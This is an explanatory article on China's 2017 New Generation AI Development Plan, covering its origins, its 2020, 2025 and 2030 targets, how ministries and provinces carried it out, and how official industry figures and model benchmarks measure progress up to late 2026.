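# China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and its three-step goals

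## What the 2017 plan says and where it came from

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), is a policy document in which China's cabinet, the State Council, set goals for artificial intelligence (AI) for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The State Council completed it on July 8, 2017, as document number 35 of that year, and released it on July 20. English readers usually know the 2030 goal, the most famous of the three, as making China "the world's primary AI innovation center". That wording comes from DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), a full translation by four China specialists.

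The 2017 plan is a State Council plan, which sets direction. It is not a law, which would have to come from the legislature, and it contains no penalties for missing a target. It also names no sum of public spending. Officials were to make full use of existing funds and facilities, and the market was to have the main role in allocating resources. Money came later, through separate calls for proposals. In one, the *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*, China's Ministry of Science and Technology offered 560 million yuan (roughly 80 million US dollars) for 22 research tasks.

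The plan's force comes from the rank of the State Council, which issued it. In the covering notice, translated by the Foundation for Law and International Affairs in *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council instructed every provincial government and central ministry to "carefully implement" the plan. Ministries then wrote narrower programmes. The state newspaper China Daily gave a roughly accurate description of the plan when it called it a "guideline" in Zhang's *Push for AI to strengthen global links* (2017).

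In *Beijing's AI Strategy*, Laskai noted that China issues many such plans every year, most of them vague and soon forgotten, but thought this one stood out for its vision, though not for its detail. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, who translated the plan, were less enthusiastic in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). They contrasted it with the Moon landing, which had a single clear objective, and thought it looked more like a wish list, with some phrases included only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. But they also warned against dismissing it, because officials spend real political capital on drafting such a text.

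### Where the plan came from

Press accounts in 2017 said that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, played a large part in the plan's origins. Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI* cited a New York Times report in which two unnamed professors who advised the government on AI said that AlphaGo's victories had played a role. The investor Kai-Fu Lee notes in *AI Superpowers* that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie, then the world's best Go player, lost to the program in May 2017.

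The decision to draw up a plan came about ten months before the Ke Jie match, so that match cannot have prompted it. At a State Council Information Office (2017) briefing the day after the release, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, traced the plan to July 2016, when Xu Kuangdi and other academicians proposed a major national AI programme. The leadership quickly adopted the idea, and the science ministry, the state planning commission and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted the plan with several hundred experts. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 was early enough to have had an influence, and the professors' remark is believable if it means that the game helped to persuade politicians.

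Li Meng's story is the government's own, and it flatters Chinese scientists. But there is good independent support for it in a paper that came out some seven months before the plan. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, set out a research agenda in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal and defined "AI 2.0" as "the new generation of AI", the phrase that became the plan's title. Pan proposed five directions:

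- turning big data into knowledge
- "crowd" intelligence, which organises many people over the internet
- "cross-media" intelligence, which combines text, images, sound and video
- hybrids of human and machine intelligence
- autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles

The same five head the plan's technical goals for 2020, and the science ministry was still organising its call for projects around them that year. Pan also concluded from Japan's "fifth-generation computer", a state project that had spent 850 million dollars by 1992 without solving its key problems, that software should lead and hardware should support it. The plan likewise puts algorithms at the core, with data and hardware as the foundation. Of all the influences on the plan, Pan's is the clearest in the text. He later became chief of the plan's strategic advisory committee, according to a biographical note in the *Notice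 of the Office of the Ministry of Education Regarding the Establishment* of an expert group, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

Much of the rest came from an earlier policy. According to the Wilson Center (2017), central agencies had already released two plans with a focus on AI by March 2017, one for robotics and one under "Internet Plus", the government's campaign to bring the internet into older industries. CSET has translated the second, from May 2016, as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. It aimed for China's overall AI technology and industry to reach "international parity" by 2018, with some technologies in the lead and a market on the scale of 100 billion yuan. The 2017 plan's first goal, to be in step with the world's advanced level by 2020, is therefore close to the 2016 goal with two more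 years to reach it. Both plans also include smaller items such as public patent pools and trial zones for AI-based public security in selected communities. The 2017 plan added a longer horizon, much more basic research, a task for the military and the State Council's authority. The 2016 plan carried out State Council guidance from 2015, so official interest in AI predates the AlphaGo matches.

The remaining possible source is the United States. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) notes that the Obama administration issued three reports on AI in 2016, one of them a national research and development strategy. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future*, a 2017 op-ed in Foreign Policy, claimed that China was following the American plan. The reports appeared late in the year, after the Chinese academicians' proposal but in time for the drafting. They probably influenced the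 opening section, where the drafters wrote that the major developed countries were hurrying out AI plans of their own. But the text never names the United States, and Pan is a closer source for the research agenda.

In the translators' commentary, Triolo and Webster also pointed to a more mundane motive, the science ministry's wish to stay relevant. They saw the ministry as a waning institution that had tied AI to nearly every programme it ran. The plan did give the ministry the office in charge of implementation.

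### The three steps

The plan divides its goals into three steps. It gives separate industry figures for the "core" AI industry and for the "related industries" whose business AI is supposed to drive.

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Overall technology and applications in step with the world's advanced level | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level overall |
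| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
| Rules and ethics | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas | First version of a system of laws, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI safety | A more complete system of laws, ethical norms and policies |

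The Chinese text of the 2030 technology goal includes the word "overall" (总体), which DigiChina's English translation omits. The word softens the claim, since a country can lead overall and still trail in particular fields.

Only the two middle rows contain numbers. To grow from 150 to 400 billion yuan in five years, the core industry has to expand by (400/150)^(1/5) − 1, or about 22% a year. Growing from 400 billion to 1 trillion over the next five years requires (1,000/400)^(1/5) − 1, or about 20% a year. Each target is "over" some amount, so these rates are calculated between minimum figures. They imply fast but steady growth, with no sudden take-off around 2030.

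By contrast, related industries, the wider measure, would have to grow by about 38% a year up to 2025 and then by only 15%. Their target size was nearly seven times that of the core industry in 2020, twelve and a half times in 2025 and ten times in 2030. The drafters gave no reason for this path. They also did not define either measure or say whether the sums allow for inflation, so whoever does the counting has a good deal of freedom. The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* put the 1 trillion yuan target at 130 billion euros.

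The goals in the technology row are harder to check. The plan lists no tests, rivals or rankings for judging "major breakthroughs" or a "world-leading level", so two honest assessors could disagree about whether China had achieved either.

### Tasks, weaknesses and risks

Most of the document consists of six "focus tasks". The longest, on research, covers basic theory, key technologies, shared platforms and the training and recruitment of talent. Another is to build a "smart economy" that uses AI in factories, farms, logistics and finance. A third is to build an "intelligent society" that uses it in schools, hospitals, elderly care, courts and city management. The remaining three cover military-civilian integration, infrastructure such as 5G networks and supercomputing centres, and a set of major state research projects.

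The plan covers public security under its goal of an intelligent society. It calls for police and security products that combine video analysis with biometric identification, and for better surveillance equipment in important public places. The opening section predicts that AI will detect changes in group thinking and psychology in time for the authorities to react, and calls AI's role in maintaining social stability irreplaceable.

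Military-civilian integration has the shortest text of the six, at one paragraph. Research institutes, universities, companies and the defence industry were to set up regular channels with one another, and technology was to flow both ways between the military and civilian sides. The military uses listed are command decisions, war-gaming and equipment. Defence is also among the fields of application for 2025 and 2030, but Creemers was right to describe it as one aim among many, alongside concerns such as the cost of health care in an ageing country.

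In 2017 the drafters ranked China second in the world in scientific papers and patents on AI and claimed a world lead in speech and image recognition. But they acknowledged that China had no major original results, was well behind the developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips, key equipment and software, and had far too few top researchers. China Daily's *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà)*, a short explainer from July 25, 2017, reports Li Meng naming much the same gaps. This is some evidence that the drafters expected the 2030 goal to take long, hard work. To help close the gaps, they encouraged Chinese firms to buy foreign companies and foreign firms to open laboratories in China, and Li Meng publicly invited Google and Amazon.

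The plan also contains an early statement of AI risk. It warns that AI could disrupt employment, law and social ethics, privacy and international norms, and says AI development must be "safe, reliable, and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Its near-term concern is jobs and its long-term concern is social ethics. It proposes holding designers accountable as well as supervising use, and working internationally on shared problems, including 机器人异化, literally the "alienation" of robots. Triolo and Webster found this attention to rules "uncommonly foresighted". Because the plan also contains the passage on monitoring group psychology, "controllable" has to be read in light of both that passage and the concern about risk.

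### Two disputed phrases

The first is the 2030 goal, 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心. Chinese has no articles and usually does not mark the plural, so the phrase can mean becoming *the* world's primary AI innovation center or *a* major one. The stronger reading prevailed outside China. DigiChina and the OECD use "primary", Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) uses "premier", and Lee uses "the centre". Within days of the plan's release, Chinese state media used the weaker reading in English. China Daily wrote "one of the major" centers, and Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) has "a major center".

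State media had a motive to play the goal down. In the same Xinhua report, Li Meng denied that the plan was aimed at challenging the status of "certain countries". The drafters' wording elsewhere is better evidence, but it is mixed. 主要 means "main" where AI is to become the main force (主要动力) behind industrial upgrading by 2025. But in the disputed phrase it follows the word for "world", as it does in 世界主要发达国家, "the world's major developed countries", which plainly refers to a group. The 2030 sentence also ends with China joining a group, the front ranks of innovative nations. "A major center" is probably the more natural reading, though grammar alone can't settle it.

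Under either translation, the State Council wanted Chinese AI to be world-leading overall by 2030 and to hold the "commanding heights" of the technology. The weaker translation removes only the idea that China must be the sole leader.

The second phrase is 通用人工智能, now the standard Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. It appears once, at the end of the first of eight items in a box on basic theories. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, translates the passage as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and takes it as an early sign that general intelligence was a research goal. DigiChina's translators rendered the term as "common AI" in 2017 and apparently did not consider it notable.

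The characters can be read as models *of general AI* or as general-purpose *models of AI*. Three items further down the same box, the drafters used 通用 for "common" computing methods in swarm intelligence, which favours the second reading. Johnson can also draw on other passages, such as the aim of AI with "strong generalization capabilities", but that is an ordinary goal in machine learning. Johnson also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term AGI, which is hard to reconcile with reading the phrase in the box as AGI. Pan, whose agenda the drafters followed closely, thought it "unlikely" that machines would surpass human general intelligence within 60 years, and wrote that the field's goal had moved away from simulating human intelligence. One ambiguous phrase is weak evidence for an AGI programme, and none of the three steps mentions one.

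The plan contains almost nothing about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents. This is understandable, because researchers at Google had described the transformer, the network design these models use, only in June 2017. Language technology is the last of eight items in the plan's box on key technologies, and it covers the analysis of short texts, text mining across languages, semantic understanding and dialogue systems. The plan gives more detail on knowledge graphs, which are structured databases of facts, and on brain-inspired chips. A few lines do anticipate later developments, calling for unsupervised learning, models with language understanding at their core and computing clusters that could support large-scale training. The plan also lists graphics processors, the chips that now train nearly all large models, as core hardware in which China needed a breakthrough.

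## How the plan is carried out

The 2017 plan created an implementation office in the Ministry of Science and Technology, with a committee of experts to advise it, and called for yearly and mid-term reviews of progress. But much of the money and many of the decisions came from other ministries, local governments and companies, and specialists disagree about how much the plan influenced them.

### The bodies in Beijing

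According to *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018), the State Council set up the office in September 2017. The science ministry led it, 15 other agencies took part, and three military organisations had seats. Its job was to coordinate the ministries, oversee the large research projects and deal with the big technology companies. The ministry announced the advisory committee on November 15. CSET counts 27 members, most of them academics. Only five came from companies (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and the chip start-up Horizon Robotics).

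The science ministry controlled most of the central government's research funding, but it was small and had rivals. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning commission, could give grants to AI companies at its own discretion. In October 2017 it announced an AI industry alliance with over 200 companies. Two months later the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published its own action plan.

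The science ministry has since lost influence. In March 2023 the leadership placed a new Communist Party commission above it and moved its responsibility for high-tech industry policy to MIIT. In August 2025 the State Council issued its next major AI policy and assigned the NDRC to coordinate it.

### Programmes, platforms and funds

MIIT's action plan for 2018–2020 (English version in DigiChina's *Translation*, 2018) set targets for individual products. By 2020, Chinese speech recognition was to reach an average accuracy of 96%, and face recognition in complex, moving scenes was to be correct over 90% of the time. Chips for data centres were to perform 128 trillion calculations a second, at over 1 trillion per watt. Firms helped to set their own targets, because the ministry brought in 30 leading companies to develop the indicators (Ding, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, 2018).

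These numbers are far easier to check than "world-leading", but some are odd. The best medical-imaging system was to detect over 95% of cases of certain common diseases, with a false negative rate below 1%. By the usual definitions, a false negative rate below 1% means that the system detects over 99% of cases. The ministry presumably used different definitions, but it did not give them.

The Ministry of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) copied the three steps almost exactly. Universities were to have a basic system for AI research by 2020 and some world-class results by 2025. By 2030 they were to be the main force behind building "the world's main AI innovation centers" (the translator's plural is a third reading of the disputed phrase). As practical measures, the ministry encouraged universities to open AI schools and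 majors, write textbooks and combine AI with other subjects.

Officials used the formula "1+N" for research. At the State Council Information Office briefing in July 2017, they explained that the "1" was a new national AI project and the "N" were existing programmes in related fields, such as robotics, cloud computing and brain science. Vice-minister Li Meng said the government would do the core, forward-looking work and leave the rest to companies. The 2018 funding round offered up to 870 million yuan, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, Uber's monograph for the US National Intelligence University.

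In the 2020 call, China's Ministry of Science and Technology described a two-step strategy of running alongside the leaders (并跑) and then running in front (领跑). The call is much more concrete than the plan. Applicants who wanted to build swarms of unmanned vehicles had to coordinate at least 100 of them, and exam-marking software had to be in regular use in at least 100 schools. One of the 22 tasks was language understanding, and its intended products included general-purpose language models, the technology that soon came to dominate the field. But the ministry did not prioritize this task over household robots or brain-inspired chips.

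The ministry also named a "national team" of companies, each of which was to run an open platform that smaller firms and researchers could use. The first five were Baidu for driverless cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging, iFlytek for speech and SenseTime for computer vision. Ten more joined in 2019. The companies had to provide funding themselves, and most of the first five were already strong in their assigned fields, so joining the team changed less for them than the title suggests. The ministry also approved pilot zones where local governments could try out AI policies. Uber lists eleven zones by the end of 2020, from Beijing and Shanghai to the rural county of Deqing, and the ministry planned about 20 by 2023.

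Larger sums came through "guidance funds", in which local governments and state-owned companies invest public money in businesses, usually hoping to attract private money as well. According to Ding, these funds had put over 1 billion US dollars into Chinese start-ups by early 2018, increasingly in AI and health care. Some funds predate the plan, including a 5-billion-dollar AI fund that the city of Tianjin announced a month earlier. One economic development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund, about nine times the amount in the science ministry's 2018 funding call, according to MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018). The comparison is rough because venture funds, unlike research grants, are meant to recover their money.

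### One province: Jiangsu

Jiangsu, a rich manufacturing province next to Shanghai, shows how a national goal becomes a local one. In May 2018 its Economic and Information Technology Commission sent cities and counties a document to carry out both the State Council's plan and MIIT's action plan. The commission counted about 360 companies in the province with some AI business and estimated their 2017 revenue from AI at about 23 billion yuan. The target for 2020 was over 100 billion yuan, which required growth of about 63% a year for three years in an industry that the commission described as being in its infancy, with few high-end products and a shortage of leading experts.

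The commission then divided the work, mostly according to what each city already did well. Nanjing was to focus on chips and robots, Suzhou on computer vision and language, Wuxi on connected devices and supercomputing, and Changzhou on robots and sensors. The province was to have five leading companies, 50 demonstration projects and four industrial clusters by 2020. Officials named dozens of firms to support, including Ecovacs, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. A company that recruited top international talent could receive up to 100 million yuan in matching funds.

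An annex lists the technologies Jiangsu province would prioritise. Most are clearly AI, such as reinforcement learning and speech databases. But the first three entries are antennas, materials for 5G radio and a system for managing quantum encryption keys, and a later entry is an operating system for smart televisions. Jiangsu's officials were carrying out the national plan and also using it to promote industries they wanted anyway.

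### Command or signal?

Many foreign observers have seen the plan as a command from the central government. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) write that Chinese AI policy is usually portrayed as comprehensive and top-down, leaving others little room for choice. In a 2019 report for the US Congress, Sayler wrote that most analysts thought China's "unified, whole-of-government effort" gave the country a distinct advantage. The Takshashila Institution's *Breaking down China's AI ambitions* is less flattering, describing a government that practises "command innovation" and tolerates waste for the sake of scale.

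The best evidence for this view comes from outside the plan. Uber notes that China introduced health-code apps nationwide in under 30 days during the COVID-19 pandemic. But that emergency involved a single task and existing technology, while the 2017 plan had hundreds of tasks, many of them with no known way of achieving them.

In a MacroPolo analysis, Matt Sheehan compares the plan with China's high-speed railway. Central officials designed the rail network, and state companies built most of it at a cost of around 360 billion dollars. In AI, private companies have the expertise, so Beijing can't design the work in the same way. Instead, Sheehan argues, it publishes a long list of things it wants and lets local officials choose among them. These officials want promotion, and they can see from a State Council plan what will impress their superiors. They mainly use subsidies, public contracts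 and demonstration projects to pursue the goals they choose. Sheehan makes exceptions for AI chips and military work, where central control is much tighter.

Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argues that the plan originated in the provinces. Fourteen provinces had already issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, and many of their later plans were the old ones relabelled, which helped them win central support. Zeng also added up eleven provinces' targets for 2020 and found that they came to a core AI industry of 344 billion yuan, when the national target was 150 billion. Shanghai's and Sichuan's targets alone would have met it. If Beijing had allocated quotas, the provincial targets should have added up to roughly the national one. The excess looks much more like competition between local leaders for companies, talent and attention.

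I find the arithmetic more convincing than the chronology.

The pre-2017 example in Zeng's article is Guangdong's February 2016 plan for "intelligent manufacturing", a much broader subject than AI. The plan came nine months after Made in China 2025, a State Council industrial policy that covers smart manufacturing and robotics. Some of these early local plans may therefore have been responses to earlier central government policy.

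The 2017 plan also seems to have changed what provinces did. In an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Ding reports that over 20 provinces issued at least 30 AI policies between the plan's release and the end of 2018. That is about twice the monthly rate in Zeng's figures for 2015 and 2016, though the two counts may define an AI policy differently. Ding describes a central government that guides while agencies, companies, laboratories and local governments pursue their own interests. This view falls between command and pure relabelling, fits Jiangsu well, and is probably the best short description of how the plan worked.

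### Waste, and the case of DeepSeek

Sheehan expected waste and corruption on the scale of tens of billions of dollars, and thought Beijing had accepted this in order to move quickly. Zeng cites a 2018 Deloitte report according to which "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake, some of them using the label to obtain subsidies. Such round figures are better read as impressions than as measurements. Without an agreed definition of AI, assessors can disagree about whether a company is fake. To measure the waste, a researcher would have to compare subsidised companies with similar unsubsidised ones, and neither estimate is based on such a comparison.

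There is firmer evidence that the plan could not sustain private investment, and investors evidently made their own judgements regardless of what the State Council wanted. According to Zeng's article, funding for China's AI industry fell 35%, from 148 billion yuan in 2018 to 97 billion in 2019, and 336 technology start-ups closed in 2019.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) drew worldwide attention in 2025, is harder to explain as a product of state command. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from a hedge fund, years after the ministry had picked its national team. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert essays, Charles Sun describes DeepSeek's open releases as a commercial bet. When computing power is scarce, a company can have good reason to give its model away and compete on efficiency, which also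 happens to suit the government. The plan may have helped DeepSeek indirectly, since students who entered the new AI degrees in 2018 would have graduated in time to join the company. But many of them would have studied computer science without the plan.

State influence is easier to see at Zhipu, another model developer. It adapted its models to Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon because, according to Sun, large public contracts had come to require compatibility with domestic hardware in practice. This pressure came from procurement policy in the 2020s and was only distantly connected to the 2017 plan.

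### AI Plus and the five-year plans

China's five-year plans set priorities for the whole economy, and AI was slow to become central to them. Martin Chorzempa, writing in the DigiChina forum, counted six mentions of AI in the 14th plan, from 2021, which treats it as one important technology among several. The 15th plan, from March 2026, mentions it 52 times.

The State Council issued AI Plus between the two, in August 2025, to spread AI through the economy. The newsletter Geopolitechs published an English text. The "adoption rate" of new AI devices, agents and other applications is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and society". These goals concern the use of AI within China, unlike the 2017 plan's goal for 2030, which concerns China's position in the world. They also include no target in yuan for the size of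 the AI industry.

The State Council did not say what the 70% is a percentage of. Geopolitechs took it to mean people, but it could also mean companies or devices, which would be very different targets. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, calls the percentages aspirational and notes that some observers read them as signals to officials and firms about where to focus. Sheehan saw much the same role for the headline goals of 2017.

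Officials appear to have learned something from the first round. An NDRC official promised to avoid "superficial or herd-like behavior" in carrying out AI Plus, and Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025) reports that the commission would follow with more detailed plans for each sector. But the incentives have not changed much. Arcesati observes that local governments are joining in despite being short of cash.

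Kendra Schaefer writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often without regard for power supply or actual demand. Local governments responded so strongly to the targets that Beijing is now moving towards direct control in this area. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for more central control over where new data centres are built and a national network to send computing work to idle ones.

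Elsewhere, the government mostly relies on financial support. Sun lists a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and energy subsidies that have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres using Chinese chips. In January 2025, state investors also set up a national AI investment fund with about 60 billion yuan, many times the funding offered in the science ministry's early calls for research.

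The new five-year plan also contains 通用人工智能, the term whose meaning in the 2017 plan is disputed. Paul Triolo reads it as AGI. Johanna Costigan prefers "general-purpose AI" and points out that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, omits the term. The planners now encourage researchers to explore "development pathways" towards it, so it is much more clearly a goal than it was in 2017, though a distant one with no date or target.

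## Progress against the 2020, 2025 and 2030 targets

The plan's clearest measure of progress is the size of the core AI industry, which, according to official figures, passed the 2025 target in 2022 and the 2030 target in 2025. The figures for those two years may not be comparable, because the counting method seems to have changed in between. Progress on technology and rules can be judged by what Chinese developers and regulators have produced.

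### Industry size

MIIT announces most of the official figures. Others come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry.

| Period | Counted by | Size of AI industry (yuan) | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | MIIT | 51 billion | over 2,600 |
| 2020 | CAICT | 303.1 billion | |
| June 2022 | MIIT | over 400 billion | over 3,000 |
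| 2024 | CAICT | over 900 billion | |
| 2025 | MIIT | over 1.2 trillion | over 6,000 |

The plan's 2020 target was a core AI industry worth over 150 billion yuan. In September 2020, an MIIT vice-minister put the industry at 51 billion yuan in 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020), so it would have had to triple in a year to meet the target. Four months later, CAICT estimated the 2020 total at 303.1 billion yuan, twice the target. Xinhua reported this as growth of 15.1%, which implies about 263 billion yuan for 2019 (303.1 ÷ 1.151), five times MIIT's number. China passed the target early if CAICT's estimate is right, but almost certainly missed it if MIIT's figure is.

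MIIT's next figure looks more consistent with CAICT's than with its own earlier one. In June 2022 the minister said the core industry had passed 400 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). That implies growth of almost 130% a year from MIIT's earlier figure of 51 billion, but about 20% a year from CAICT's 303 billion. The number of companies had risen by only about 15% since 2019. If both MIIT figures had the same basis, the average per company would have risen from about 20 million yuan to over 130 million in two and a half years. MIIT most likely moved to a broader definition.

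The figures after 2022 are easier to believe. By 2025 the number of companies had doubled and the industry had tripled, according to the MIIT figures in Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026), and those years included a worldwide AI boom. However, CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) gives over 900 billion yuan for 2024, while CCID (2026), another institute under MIIT, cites the same amount as the ministry's figure for September 2025. Officials probably repeat the last annual estimate until they have a new one. In Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (December 2, 2026), an MIIT official repeated the ministry's January figure of 1.2 trillion yuan.

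The "core" AI industry has come to include much more than AI models. *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (China Daily, 2026) reports that CAICT assigned 55% of the industry to applications, 38% to foundational infrastructure and 7% to models and software frameworks. Models and frameworks therefore make up about 84 billion yuan of the 1.2 trillion total. It is unclear how much of the sales of a company that uses AI in its products, such as a carmaker, CAICT includes. In August 2026 there was apparently still no agreed definition of the AI sector or of an AI company, since CAICT had led the drafting of two industry standards to define them.

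Local totals don't fit the national total well. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) claims nearly 350 billion yuan for 2024 and calls this half the national total. That implies a national total of about 700 billion, well short of CAICT's 900 billion. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) claims over 550 billion for 2025, or 46% of the national figure. Together, these shares would leave almost nothing for Guangdong, where Huawei and Tencent are based, or Zhejiang, where Alibaba is based. Shanghai may be using a wider measure, as its announcement omits the word "core". The cities are also rivals, and Zeng found the same kind of excess in the provinces' targets for 2020.

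The growth still appears to be real. In early 2021 the market research firm iResearch expected the industry to reach just over 450 billion yuan by 2025, and the official figure was nearly three times that. But the plan's drafters presumably meant 150 billion yuan to be a demanding target for 2020, and CAICT's measure was already far above that level in 2019. If so, they had a narrower measure in mind than CAICT's, and the 1.2 trillion yuan reported for 2025 is probably not comparable to the 1 trillion they were aiming for in 2030.

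There seems to be no official total for related industries, where the 2025 target was over 5 trillion yuan. The closest figure is in China Daily's August report, which put output growth in AI-related sectors, including integrated circuits and in-vehicle equipment, at more than 30% in the first half of 2026. Without a starting amount, that growth rate can't show whether China met the target.

### Technology up to 2025

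In 2020, China seemed on track to meet the first technology goal, which was to be in step with the world's advanced level. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that the Chinese companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the global market for face recognition. China had also become the largest producer of AI research papers, and Alibaba and Baidu had designed their own AI chips. Many in the Communist Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States and perhaps overtaken it in key areas. Paper counts are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because they measure volume rather than originality.

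OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed assessments of whether China had met its 2020 goal. Chinese companies had nothing comparable, and Singer and Sheehan write that it showed Chinese AI had fallen behind despite years of heavy investment. In 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, China was in step in vision and speech but already behind in language models, the field that turned out to matter most. Because the goal referred to China's overall level, it is fairest to call it partly met.

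DeepSeek reversed opinion again in January 2025 by releasing R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's AI industry institute, says in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that China was two to three years behind in large models before DeepSeek and two to three months behind afterwards. The change was probably less abrupt. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, had already roughly matched OpenAI's seven-month-old GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a composite of tests.

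The 2025 goal had two parts. One was for some technologies and applications to lead the world, and open-weight models are the best evidence that China achieved this. In a report published with a second committee, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concedes that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, in the 30 days to early October 2026. However, OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its customers care a good deal about price.

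China's position in robotics is less certain. MIIT counts more than 400 Chinese models of humanoid robot, but the number of products does not establish a technical lead. CAICT's January report describes humanoids as being at an early stage and used mainly for teaching, research, shows and reception work. It also mentions a shortage of training data and a sharp drop in performance on unfamiliar tasks.

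The other part of the goal was "major breakthroughs" in basic theory, and there is little evidence of these. CAICT cites GRPO, a DeepSeek method that it calls the most widely adopted algorithm for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in large models. GRPO is an important contribution, but it is more engineering than theory. CAICT also acknowledges that the trillion-parameter models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Ant Group did not bring a leap in ability like that of OpenAI's o1, which established step-by-step reasoning in 2024.

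### The gap in 2026

The 2030 goal is for China to lead overall. At the end of 2026 it does not, but it is close behind in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

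The 93 days include time that passed after Kimi's release. Kimi was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. DeepSeek-R1, which drew more attention in 2025, was 130 days behind at its release.

Other measurements give longer gaps. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used a different index, from the research group Epoch AI, and found an average lag of four months since January. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), matched the best closed models of half a year earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI),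 put two slightly older Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, on which the lag was about seven months.

Some of the spread comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably the better guide to new tasks. Gaps in percent are even harder to interpret, because they depend on how a test awards points and can be small when both models are near the top of the scale. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the top Chinese and American models at about 3% in October, down from 15%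 earlier in the year. On Raschka's index, Kimi was 8% below the leader two months later.

The lags in months all compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, and one of these could be ahead of Kimi. Raschka notes that American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer. The private American models probably matter more, because the strongest American laboratories have more computing power and hold back more of what they build. The Center for a New American Security's *Red Lines* (2026) places China 3 to 12 months behind, a range that allows for much of this uncertainty.

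The lag in months also doesn't show how China keeps up. The House committees found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. The committees were arguing for tougher policy, and their finding does not establish how much of the progress depends on distillation. If the share is large, a three-month gap today is weak evidence that China could take the lead, because developers can only distil models that already exist.

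### Chips and export controls

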